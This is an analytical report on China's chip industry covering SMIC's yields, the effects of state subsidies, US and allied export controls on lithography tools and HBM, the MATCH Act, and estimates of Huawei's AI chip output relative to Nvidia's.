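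SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Kennedy gives a reported range of 20–40%, compared with 90% for TSMC, but these numbers probably describe chips of different sizes. If defects land at random, a yield of 90% on a die of 400 mm², the size Huawei now uses for AI, would require only 0.026 defects per square centimetre, which is lower than foundries normally achieve. A yield of 90% is more plausible for a phone-sized die of about 100 mm², and the same process would then yield

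0.90^4 ≈ 66%

on the larger die. SMIC's range, on the other hand, makes more sense for large dies. If only 40% of its 100 mm² dies worked, fewer than 3% of its 400 mm² dies would, and it could hardly supply Huawei at all.

On this reading, TSMC gets 1.6 to 3.3 times as many working dies from a wafer as SMIC, rather than 2.3 to 4.5 times. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chip also fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's. A TSMC wafer therefore carries roughly three to seven times as many working transistors as a SMIC wafer. The estimate is rough, especially because designers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip and still sell it.

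SMIC's weaknesses haven't hurt its sales. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with nearly 91% of it from China. Chinese designers of AI chips are growing even faster. Cambricon's revenue more than doubled in the first half of 2026 to 6 billion yuan. Sixty Chinese technology executives surveyed that June said their companies planned to spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on local chips over the next year, up from 30%. Tom's Hardware attributes most of SMIC's recovery to export controls, which keep Chinese AI companies from using TSMC or Samsung instead. Because these customers have no alternative, SMIC can make good profits despite poor yields.

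### The 70% target

Made in China 2025, the government's 2015 industrial plan, is best known in the chip industry for its goal of meeting 70% of the country's chip needs from domestic production by 2025. China missed it by a wide margin. Chinese companies made 4.5% of the world's chip sales, according to the trade association's 2025 figures. If China buys about 30% of the world's chips, a common rough estimate, these companies could have met at most 15% of its demand, even if they had sold every chip at home. They could have met 70% only if China bought 6.4% of the world's chips or less, and it buys far more than that because it assembles much of the world's electronics.

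The percentage would be higher if it included chips that foreign companies make in China. But those companies follow their own governments' export rules, so their fabs add little to China's security of supply. The more recent 70% target that Tom's Hardware mentions is for the share of silicon wafers, not chips, that China sources at home in 2026.

### The OECD's estimate of what subsidies caused

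These market shares don't show what would have happened without state support. Chinese companies might have gained some of this share anyway, because China has a huge electronics industry, many engineers and, since 2022, a home market partly closed to foreign suppliers.

OECD's *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (2025) tries to isolate the effect of subsidies. It uses an earlier version of the MAGIC database of company subsidies, with 482 companies in 14 sectors between 2005 and 2022. In simplified form, the model is

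change in market share = β × (company's subsidy rate − competitors' average rate) + other factors

Here β is the market share a company gains in a year for each extra percentage point of subsidy. The other factors include lasting differences between companies, such as management quality.

Governments may favour companies that are already growing, so a simple correlation between subsidies and growth could be misleading. The OECD tries to correct for this in two ways. One predicts a company's subsidies from outside factors that should not affect its performance directly. The other adjusts for differences between companies that receive a lot and companies that receive little. Depending on the method, an extra percentage point of subsidy raised a company's market share by 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points. That is substantial, because the median company's share rises or falls by only 0.12 points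 a year.

To find how much of a gain in market share the subsidies explain, the OECD multiplies β by the company's subsidy advantage and divides by that gain. Suppose a company's subsidy rate is 3 points above its competitors' and its market share grows by 0.4 points a year. If β is 0.08, subsidies explain 0.24 points, or 60% of the gain. They would explain 30% at the bottom of the OECD's range for β and 98% at the top.

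Using its own data for 2005 to 2023, the OECD attributed 22% of market share gains to subsidies for companies that gained share, and 59% for companies based in China. Its press release describes this as 22% "rising to 60% for Chinese firms", but the 22% excludes companies that lost share, while the 59% includes any Chinese companies that did. Losses shrink the net gain that the calculation divides by, which raises the percentage. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much more subsidies contributed to the gains of successful Chinese companies than to those of successful companies elsewhere. The 59% is also quite uncertain. If it relies on the highest estimate of β, using the lowest would reduce it to 18%.

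The result is even weaker evidence about chips in particular, because the model pools all the sectors, from cement to aerospace. It also leaves out state equity, the main form of support for Chinese chipmakers. The model mostly compares each year's subsidies with the same year's results, so it can miss effects that take longer. CXMT, for example, had its first full-year profit nine years after Hefei's first investment.

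The OECD study found that subsidies raised companies' market shares but brought no significant gain in productivity or profitability. The OECD infers that companies used the money to charge less. Lower prices win customers most easily when products are interchangeable, as memory chips of the same type nearly are. The OECD notes that buyers of more specialised products, such as advanced chips, respond less to price. Discounting a slow AI chip also doesn't give China the computing power of a fast one.

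Research on Chinese companies alone has had similar results. CSIS's *Wins and Losses* describes a study by the economists Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li of 1,120 listed companies that reported support under Made in China 2025 between 2015 and 2018. The companies spent more on research relative to sales, but the study found no increase in their patents, productivity or profitability. Four years may be too short to judge chip research, because a new manufacturing process can take longer than that to reach production.

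### Replies from China

According to the South China Morning Post's *China rejects OECD report*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the OECD's findings in June 2026, complaining that the OECD's definition of subsidies departs from the international consensus. The ministry also said that the OECD attributes Chinese companies' success solely to subsidies and ignores their scale, efficiency and technical progress. The second complaint misstates the finding, since an estimate of 59% leaves 41% for other causes. But the ministry has a point about efficiency, because although the OECD found that subsidies didn't make companies more productive, Chinese companies could have become more productive for other reasons.

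Zhu and Guo, of the Chinese think tank CF40, reply in more detail. Using annual reports from 2018 to 2025, they divided the listed companies they studied into a "new economy", which includes chips, and an "old economy" of industries such as construction and power. They based the division on research spending and profitability. About two-thirds of subsidies went to the old economy. Among new-economy companies that need a lot of plant and equipment, subsidies fell from 35.6% of net profit in 2018 to 17.3% in 2025. These companies got 60% of their outside finance from equity and the rest from debt.

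Zhu and Guo also question how the OECD measures cheap loans, which make up two-thirds of the subsidies it finds at Chinese companies. By their account, the OECD treats China's loan prime rate, a benchmark for bank lending, as the lowest rate a sound borrower could expect. In March 2026, however, 48.8% of loans had rates below the benchmark, so borrowing below it is weak evidence of a subsidy. This is a serious objection to the OECD's total for Chinese industry, though state banks may have lowered interest rates throughout the economy, in which case even an average rate includes some subsidy. The objection matters less for chips, because technology companies receive little of their support through loans.

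SMIC is one of Zhu and Guo's main examples. In 2018 its subsidies were over three times its net profit and almost 5% of its revenue. By 2025 they were down to 22% of profit and 2.3% of revenue. If its revenue of about $2.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 was typical of the year, its subsidies rose from 1.1 billion yuan in 2018 to about 1.5 billion in 2025. Its dependence on subsidies fell because its sales and profits grew faster than they did. Some of those profits came from a market that export controls had closed to its strongest competitors.

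Zhu and Guo's argument is weakest on equity when applied to chips, because they treat equity as market finance even when the state is the investor. Their sample also leaves out unlisted companies such as Huawei, and CXMT, which listed only in July 2026. To test whether subsidies matter, they subtract them from each group's revenue and profit, and find that the new economy's margins still hold up better than the old economy's. This test measures how much subsidies add to reported profits, but not whether SMIC would have built the same fabs or found the same lenders without state backing in its unprofitable years.

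Zhu and Guo argue more convincingly about the future than about the past. Established Chinese chipmakers now earn enough to pay for much of their own growth in mature chips, so ending grants would probably not reverse that growth.

### Learning by doing and foreign technology

Many governments hope that a subsidised chipmaker will learn by doing until it no longer needs the subsidy. Goldberg and colleagues tested this idea by estimating how far costs fall as a foundry gains experience, using the same model they had used to look for hidden subsidies.

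Goldberg and colleagues found that foundries do learn from making chips, but less than the industry commonly believes. A foundry learned very little from making more of one product in one factory. It learned more across technologies within the same company, and knowledge also spread between companies in different countries. The researchers cannot identify how it spread, but they suspect that chip designers carried it, because a designer that works with foundries in several countries helps each of them solve problems.

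A lower learning rate both helps and hurts China. If, for illustration, costs fell by only 5% with each doubling of cumulative output, a newcomer five doublings behind the leader would have costs 29% higher. At the older DRAM rate of 20%, its costs would be three times as high. Starting late would therefore matter less at the lower rate, but subsidising output would also do less to improve a foundry's process, so SMIC could not reach TSMC's yields merely by making more chips at a loss.

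Contact with foreign companies would matter more. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think China has lagged behind South Korea and Taiwan, despite similar policies, because those two were American allies and had better access to foreign technology. The knowledge also doesn't spread automatically, and companies or governments can cut a country off from it.

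These results are preliminary and rest largely on changes in wafer prices between 2004 and 2014, before most of the present export controls and SMIC's work at 7 nm. Making 7 nm chips without EUV may involve more trial and error within a single factory than the processes in the data did. If so, SMIC would benefit more from experience than the model implies.

### Success or failure?

Kennedy sorts Chinese industries by whether they have succeeded and whether they have disrupted the rest of the world. He calls electric vehicles a disruptive success, commercial aircraft a "conforming failure", and advanced chips a "disruptive failure". China has spent more on chips than on almost any other industry, he argues, and is still far behind in the most valuable parts of the industry. He doesn't expect China to catch up soon, partly because its rivals keep advancing. US chip companies spend 17.7% of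 their sales on research, almost twice the Chinese rate, and their sales are much larger. Electric cars suited China better because companies could improve them step by step in a huge market and foreign carmakers were slow to commit to them, whereas the leading chip companies guard their position closely.

Ho, a doctoral student at Berkeley writing for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), thinks the support has achieved considerable success. Despite the waste, he credits rivalry between local governments with producing strong companies, including CXMT, YMTC and the toolmaker SiCarrier. Since he wrote in May 2025, CXMT has made its first annual profit and listed successfully, which supports his case. SiCarrier is a weaker example because Ho relies on breakthroughs the company had announced, which don't establish that its machines work in a fab.

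Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different chips. Kennedy's evidence of failure concerns leading-edge logic and AI processors. His evidence of disruption comes partly from mature chips and memory, where Chinese companies have undercut foreign prices, which they could hardly have done if they had failed there too. Ho writes mostly about the areas where Chinese companies have done well.

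Subsidies can waste money and still win market share. Chinese shipbuilders received about 550 billion yuan in subsidies between 2006 and 2013, according to a study that CSIS describes. The yards' extra lifetime profits came to only 18% of that sum, and more than half of the country's shipyards later disappeared. The policy still took a large part of the world market from Japan and South Korea. The government might do the same with chips if it cares more about capacity than profit.

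Ho's argument is weakest for the most advanced chips, where rival fabs would have to split scarce machines and engineers and SMIC still has no Chinese competitor in mass production. Kennedy's conclusion therefore fits AI processors better for now. A second Chinese foundry making 7 nm chips in volume, or a large improvement in SMIC's yields, would be a good reason to revise this assessment.

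## What export controls keep China from buying

Chinese chipmakers buy more equipment than anyone else, but they cannot buy the machines that would take them well beyond 7 nm. What they can buy depends mainly on the American, Dutch and Japanese governments.

### The rules since 2019

The control with the largest effect so far keeps China from buying EUV machines. It began in 2019, when the Dutch government, under heavy US pressure, blocked ASML's first delivery of one to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter post, says the machine contained too little American technology for US law to apply. US officials instead showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

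The US government has since given itself a stronger tool, the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. It used the rule against Huawei in 2020 and later extended it to chipmaking machines. The main steps were:

- 2019: The Netherlands blocks EUV sales. The United States puts Huawei on its Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive US technology. SMIC follows in 2020 and YMTC in 2022.
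- October 2022: The United States requires licences for AI chips above a performance threshold and for tools going to advanced Chinese fabs.
- July 2023: Japan starts licensing exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment.
- September 2023: The Netherlands starts licensing ASML's best DUV machines.
- October 2023: The United States redraws its thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just below them, such as the H800.
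- September 2024: The Netherlands takes over the licensing of two older DUV models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from the United States.
- December 2024: The United States restricts HBM and 24 more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and adds about 140 companies to the Entity List.
- September 2025: The United States extends its restrictions to companies that listed companies own, then suspends the change in November.
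- April 2026: The United States tells toolmakers to stop some shipments to two Hua Hong plants.
- May 2026: The United States says that companies with headquarters in China need licences for advanced chips even at their foreign subsidiaries.
- November 2026: The United States issues a rule against remote use of advanced AI chips by Chinese companies.

As of June 2026, the US had not substantively updated its rules on chips and chipmaking tools since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The Biden administration had updated them every year, but the Trump administration has preferred letters and guidance, and has sometimes loosened the rules. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales. That decision may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips for a year, according to The Standard's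 *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*.

Without the suspended rule on affiliates, a listed company can set up a subsidiary that is not itself on the list. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

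Controls aimed at particular factories are also hard to enforce. One of the two Hua Hong plants, Fab 6 in Shanghai, makes 28 and 22 nm chips, according to its operator's website. Reuters sources cited in Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026) say its engineers have also been developing a 7 nm process there. The website doesn't mention the other plant. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, welcomed the order but warned in The Straits Times' *US orders chip equipment makers to halt some shipments* that it would have no effect unless it also covered the toolmakers' foreign subsidiaries.

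### The position in December 2026

The table gives the main restrictions in early December 2026 and what three bills before Congress would change.

| Item | Can Chinese companies get it legally? | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | No | Congress would write the ban into law |
| ASML's best DUV machines | In practice, no | Congress would write the ban into law |
| Older immersion DUV machines | Yes, with a Dutch licence | Ban on sales to all of China |
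| Servicing by ASML and Tokyo Electron | Yes | US permission needed for restricted tools |
| Servicing of advanced fabs by US toolmakers | No | None |
| HBM | Only inside a chip that is itself legal to sell | None |
| Nvidia's Blackwell and newer chips | No | Ban in law for at least 18 months |
| Remote use of advanced AI chips abroad | Increasingly restricted | Further restrictions |

The status of the November rule on remote use is slightly unclear. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal passage that calls the rule "proposed" and says it would require licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. But the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) says the Commerce Department issued the rule on 16 November, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to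 tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, for Bloomberg, describes it as enacted.

For chipmaking, the most important of the three bills is the MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water, to anyone in China. The bill also names SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei and covers all their subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have five to eight months, depending on the version of the bill, to adopt equivalent rules. After that, the US would apply its own rules to the allies' companies. The Dutch government calls this "unacceptable", and the European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill.

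The original bill would also have stopped ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing machines they had already sold to the five companies. The latest version requires US permission instead, according to Eastland. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, so all three will probably become law. Congress had not voted on them by early December.

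### What a foundry does without EUV

If ASML may not sell a machine to SMIC, a larger grant doesn't help SMIC buy it. SMIC can spend the money on getting finer patterns out of the machines it has. How far this works depends on the smallest line a lithography machine can print in one pass, which is roughly

line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. It is 1.35 for an immersion DUV machine and 0.33 for the EUV machines in common use. The factor k depends on the process and is about 0.28 at best. A DUV machine can therefore print lines about 40 nm wide, and an EUV machine lines about 11 nm wide.

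Each line also needs a gap of the same width, so lines printed in a single DUV pass can repeat every 80 nm at best. The finest metal lines repeat about every 40 nm on TSMC's 7 nm chips and about every 28 nm on its 5 nm chips, so DUV machines need at least two passes for the finest layers at 7 nm and at least three at 5 nm.

In the simplest form of multi-patterning, the fab prints every second line and etches it into the wafer. It then coats the wafer again, aligns it and prints the lines in between. Every extra pass adds coating, exposure, developing, etching, cleaning and inspection, so the fab needs more machines for all of these steps. Another method deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two narrow walls. The walls need no separate alignment, but the fab usually needs further passes to cut them to length.

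In multi-patterning, small errors add up from pass to pass and can distort the spacing between lines, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*. The extra passes also wear out the machines faster, so they need more maintenance and spare parts. A fab that relies on multi-patterning is therefore more vulnerable to losing ASML's engineers than one that prints the same layers in a single pass.

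### How much of a subsidy the control absorbs

An invented example shows the effect on costs. Suppose a foundry with EUV spends $10,000 on a wafer, including $4,000 on patterning. The wafer holds 150 dies, and 80% of them work. A foundry without EUV needs twice as many patterning passes, and only 40% of its dies work.

| | With EUV | Without EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Patterning, per wafer | $4,000 | $8,000 |
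| Everything else, per wafer | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Working dies per wafer | 120 | 60 |
| Cost per working die | $83 | $233 |

The cost per working die rises 2.8 times. More generally,

cost multiple = (1 + s × (p − 1)) × (old yield / new yield)

where s is patterning's share of the original wafer cost and p is the factor by which the passes increase. With s = 0.4 and p = 2, the extra passes raise the cost of a wafer 1.4 times, and the lower yield doubles the cost of each working die. If patterning made up the whole cost of a wafer, the multiple would be 4.

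Suppose the foundry without EUV spends $933 million a year to make 4 million working dies, and its competitor spends $333 million for the same number. If the state gives the foundry without EUV $1 billion a year, $600 million only brings its costs down to the competitor's level. The other $400 million can pay for expansion.

The effect on output is larger than the effect on cost. With twice as many passes, each lithography machine finishes half as many wafers, and each wafer yields half as many working dies. A fab with ten machines therefore produces a quarter as many working dies and would need thirty more machines to make up the difference. China more than doubled its stock of ASML's DUV machines after 2023, to about 340, and bought over $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. That implies a price of roughly $75 million each, so thirty more would cost about $2.25 billion. The Big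 Fund could easily afford that, but China can buy the machines only while the Dutch government allows the sale.

The yields in the example resemble the figures industry insiders gave Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, about 40% for multi-patterned chips against the usual 80%. But not all of that gap comes from the EUV ban. TSMC launched its first 7 nm process in 2018 using only DUV machines and sold the chips profitably, so a foundry with enough experience and good supporting tools can do well at 7 nm without EUV. The example also doubles the passes on every layer, although a real chip needs multi-patterning only on the finest layers. It also ignores the price of EUV machines, around $200 million each. At 7 nm, the ban alone probably raises the cost of a die by less than 2.8 times.

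David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese foundries "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Epoch AI is a little more optimistic. It expects SMIC's next process to fit 20% more transistors into the same area, but it expects nothing denser than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade. TSMC plans to introduce 1.6 nm and 1.4 nm processes by then. More subsidy could pay for the extra DUV passes that denser chips need, but each pass further lowers yield and takes more machine time.

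### Tools for high-bandwidth memory

Memory makers face a similar problem with HBM, which requires dense DRAM dies. The leading companies use EUV to print the finest layers of their newest dies. CXMT has to use multi-patterning, which again requires extra passes and lowers each machine's output. It nevertheless began mass production of fifth-generation DRAM this way in September 2026, according to VietTimes.

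To stack the dies, a fab must also etch deep, narrow holes through each one, fill them with copper, grind the die thin and bond it to the next. Worse tools make each step slower and ruin more dies, and a bad die found late can waste a whole stack of good ones. A subsidy can pay for the wasted stacks, but the fab still ships less memory.

Subsidies can help more with stacking HBM than with lithography, because stacking relies mainly on etching, deposition and bonding machines. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and in short supply. A subsidised toolmaker could therefore make substitutes for many of the restricted HBM tools within a few years. The DRAM dies will be harder to improve as long as CXMT lacks EUV.

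### How far Chinese lithography has got

China has far more foreign DUV machines than it could soon replace with its own. VietTimes puts Chinese output at about five DUV machines a year. At that rate, it would take almost 70 years to replace the 343 that China had imported from ASML by early 2026. A factory that has just started production can increase output quickly, so the 70-year figure mainly shows that Chinese lithography is still at an early stage.

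SMEE has an immersion machine, the SSA/800-10W, but in April 2026 Tom's Hardware could find no confirmation that any fab used it in production. In July, *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, relayed a report that an unnamed Chinese company had begun producing immersion machines. Investors sold American chip shares in response. But a machine can leave its factory long before a foundry trusts it, and there were no public figures for how many wafers the new machines process an hour, how large their alignment errors are or how often they break down.

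China is further from making its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen that could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took well over a decade to turn an early prototype into a machine for mass production, though a team that knows what worked can skip some dead ends. Epoch AI doesn't expect advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030.

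SiCarrier, the Huawei-backed toolmaker, may matter sooner through its other machines. According to Reuters sources cited in Newsmax, it supported the 7 nm work at Hua Hong's Fab 6, where Hua Hong initially plans to make a few thousand wafers a month. The sources also said Huawei wants to move part of its AI chip production there from SMIC. If Hua Hong's plan works, SMIC will no longer be China's only source of 7 nm chips. But Hua Hong still needs DUV machines, and without new imports it would have to use ones already in China.

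Chinese companies prepared for tighter rules by buying early. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). State money helped by letting companies buy machines before they needed them. But the stockpiled machines still need parts and maintenance, and they cannot make chips beyond the limits of DUV.

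### How much China depends on foreign servicing

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. IO+ says that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, and some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year. If they are right, refusing to allow servicing would reduce chip output much sooner than a ban on new machines.

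ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese fabs would stop production. Most of the engineers are locally hired Chinese who could do the same work for a new employer at higher pay. Spare parts would be a bigger problem. DUV machines regularly need new lasers, which come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, and it isn't clear whether the MATCH Act would stop those companies from supplying them. Beijing RSLaser might provide a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell copied parts.

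Local engineers can probably keep older machines running for mature chips, where small alignment errors matter less. Multi-patterning at 7 nm requires much more precise alignment, so losing ASML's parts and software would probably hurt SMIC's AI chip production first.

### How long controls take to work

Controls on finished AI chips take effect fastest. A company typically needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install the chips, then another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. The effect on new Chinese models should therefore appear after one to two years, or slightly more. The effect on services that run existing models appears sooner, because they can use new chips as soon as a data centre installs them.

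Controls on chipmaking machines take about five years to have much effect. A fab keeps using the machines it has, so at first a ban affects only its expansion plans. It takes several years for the lack of new machines to limit chip production, and one or two more for that to affect AI systems. The EUV ban, for example, had little effect on SMIC in 2019, when SMIC was not yet making 7 nm chips, but by about 2023 SMIC needed EUV machines to advance further.

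Stockpiles can lengthen the delay between a ban and its effects. If Congress passes the MATCH Act in December 2026, sales of older DUV machines might stop between May and August 2027. CXMT and YMTC could keep expanding until late 2029 with the machines they have stored, so the ban would affect Chinese AI systems around 2031. Restrictions on servicing could hurt yields as early as 2028 if the US government refuses to permit the work and local engineers can't do it themselves.

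The ban on buying finished high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many new AI chips China can make once stockpiles run out, and the ban on tools limits how fast Chinese memory makers can expand.

### Do the controls backfire?

Critics of wider controls argue that they will speed up the development of the Chinese industry they are meant to hold back. Their argument has four premises:

1. Controls give Chinese fabs a reason to buy domestic tools.
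2. Controls lead the Chinese government to spend more.
3. Domestic toolmakers use the extra orders and money to learn.
4. This learning helps China more than the loss of foreign machines hurts it.

There is good evidence that buyers are responding to export controls. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that even the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix have been testing Chinese tools in case the United States restricts exports and maintenance further. Chinese tools cost 20–30% less than Western ones, which would be attractive even without controls, but fear of losing a supplier is a strong reason to start testing.

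The controls' effect on state spending is harder to establish. The Big Fund was already growing before the broad controls of October 2022. Its second phase, in 2019, was 47% larger than its first, and its third, in 2024, was 69% larger than its second. The 1 trillion yuan package that Reuters reported two months after the October 2022 controls never appeared. The controls may have changed what the government spends money on more than how much it spends.

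Chinese toolmakers almost certainly learn from the extra orders. They had struggled mainly to persuade advanced fabs to try their machines, and a fab that can't buy foreign ones has little choice. Foreign toolmakers lose sales that help pay for their research. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and a larger share at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, according to Hindustan Times. If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, a Chinese company could hire ASML's local engineers and take the machines apart to copy them.

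Controls can also change how Chinese companies use chips. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied how often developers copied open language-model projects to modify them. Around major US policy decisions, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and 0.012 among American ones. Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that need less computing power. The timing fits the argument that controls backfire, but other events in those weeks, such as the release of a popular model, could explain some of the difference. Using chips more efficiently lets Chinese companies do more with the chips they have, but it doesn't give Chinese foundries any new capability.

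The usual reply is that China was pursuing self-reliance long before 2022. SMEE was founded in 2002. The government published its chip guidelines in 2014 and its 70% target in 2015, and the five-year plan for 2016–20 made technological self-reliance a national priority, as Jin and colleagues note. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and supports the MATCH Act, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out. If he is right, selling more machines would only delay ASML's loss of the Chinese market and give Chinese foundries more capacity in the meantime.

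This reply is only partly convincing. The government did want domestic tools, but Chinese fabs kept buying foreign ones. In 2021, seven years after the guidelines, local toolmakers still had less than a tenth of the market. Controls gave fab managers a commercial reason to buy domestic tools, which government policy had failed to make them do.

The stronger reply is that China still lags in lithography. The Dutch blocked EUV sales to China in 2019, and seven years later no Chinese company was selling an EUV machine. If ASML had been free to sell, SMIC could have bought EUV machines and might well be making chips at 5 nm or below with good yields. China will probably have its own EUV machine sooner because of the ban, but so far the ban has hurt Chinese foundries far more than it has helped them.

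The argument that export controls backfire is much stronger for tools that Chinese companies can nearly make already. Banning foreign cleaning, etching or deposition machines gives a capable local competitor a protected market, and fabs lose little performance by using its machines instead. Congress seems to have partly recognised this, since it removed a China-wide ban on one kind of advanced etching machine from the MATCH Act.

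It is difficult to decide whether to ban sales of older DUV machines to China. Chinese companies have begun to make immersion machines but can't yet supply many, so a ban would hurt China for several years, but it would also guarantee customers for the first Chinese company to make a good one. A ban would also restrict the supply of mature chips and ordinary memory, which are both already scarce. Hindustan Times puts China's share of the world's 28 nm chips at two-thirds, about twice other estimates, but even a third is large enough for a ban to affect carmakers. China may also retaliate by limiting exports of raw materials, and in 2026 it adopted decrees under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties if they break contracts in order to comply with foreign sanctions.

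If a ban on older DUV machines led China to build a competitive machine in 2031 instead of 2035, Chinese foundries would have fewer machines than they wanted from the late 2020s until 2031. From 2031, the United States and its allies could no longer hold them back by restricting DUV machines. Whether that trade-off is good for the United States depends mainly on how much AI chips matter before 2031 compared with afterward.

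## How to estimate China's supply of AI chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's AI chip production in 2026 more than any other component. Epoch AI therefore starts its 2026 model of Huawei's production with memory and calculates how many chips Huawei can build with it. It measures output in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.

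### From memory wafers to computing power

The calculation has two steps:

chips = HBM wafers × usable memory per wafer × Huawei's share / memory per chip

computing power = chips × H100-equivalents per chip

Most Chinese HBM should come from CXMT. Epoch AI uses estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT started 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will start 30,000 a month in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats each figure as the rate CXMT reaches at the end of the year, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing the chip that uses it. With these two adjustments, it estimates that chips finished in 2026 will use the equivalent of about 90,000 wafers, a quarter of the 360,000 that CXMT would start in a full year at 30,000 a month.

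Other Chinese designers also want CXMT's HBM, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of it in 2026 and 65% in 2028. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller memory maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Under these assumptions, Huawei gets about 76,500 wafers of HBM in 2026. Epoch AI expects these to provide enough memory for only 240,000 chips, or about three per wafer, because CXMT is new to HBM and many of its stacks will fail.

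These 240,000 chips are Ascend 950DTs, probably with 96 GB of memory each, so Huawei needs about 23 million GB of memory. A 950DT can do a million billion calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, a common format in AI. An H100 can do almost twice as many, so each 950DT counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents, and all of them together count as 120,000.

Epoch AI calculates that ten times Huawei's domestic memory supply in 2028 would cost over $40 billion at $15 per GB, which implies that the supply itself is about 270 million GB. Huawei's main chip that year will be the Ascend 960, which is due to carry 288 GB, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian report on Huawei's plans.

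| Step | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers per month, end of year | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of them | 75% | 65% |
| Usable Chinese memory for Huawei (million GB) | 23 | 270 |
| Memory per chip (GB) | 96 | 288 |
| Chips | 240,000 | 930,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Huawei's output (million H100-equivalents) | 0.12 | Just under 1 |
| Nvidia's output (million H100-equivalents) | 23 | Nearly 100 |

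With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2028.

### Huawei's actual output in 2026

Huawei can make many more than 240,000 chips in 2026 because it also has foreign HBM and uses slower memory in some chips. Epoch AI estimates the mix as follows, with each type's computing power calculated from Epoch's figures.

| Chip | Memory | Number | Million H100-equivalents |
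|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.38 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.34 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.12 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 0.88 |

Nvidia should make 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei, and its average chip is between six and seven times as powerful. The computing power of Huawei's output should therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share would be no more than 6%.

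Huawei has adapted to the HBM shortage by building the 950PR for work where slow memory matters less. The chip's memory resembles LPDDR, the type used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large numbers. An AI model first processes a user's whole request, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little movement of data. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to read much of the model from memory again. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage and reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

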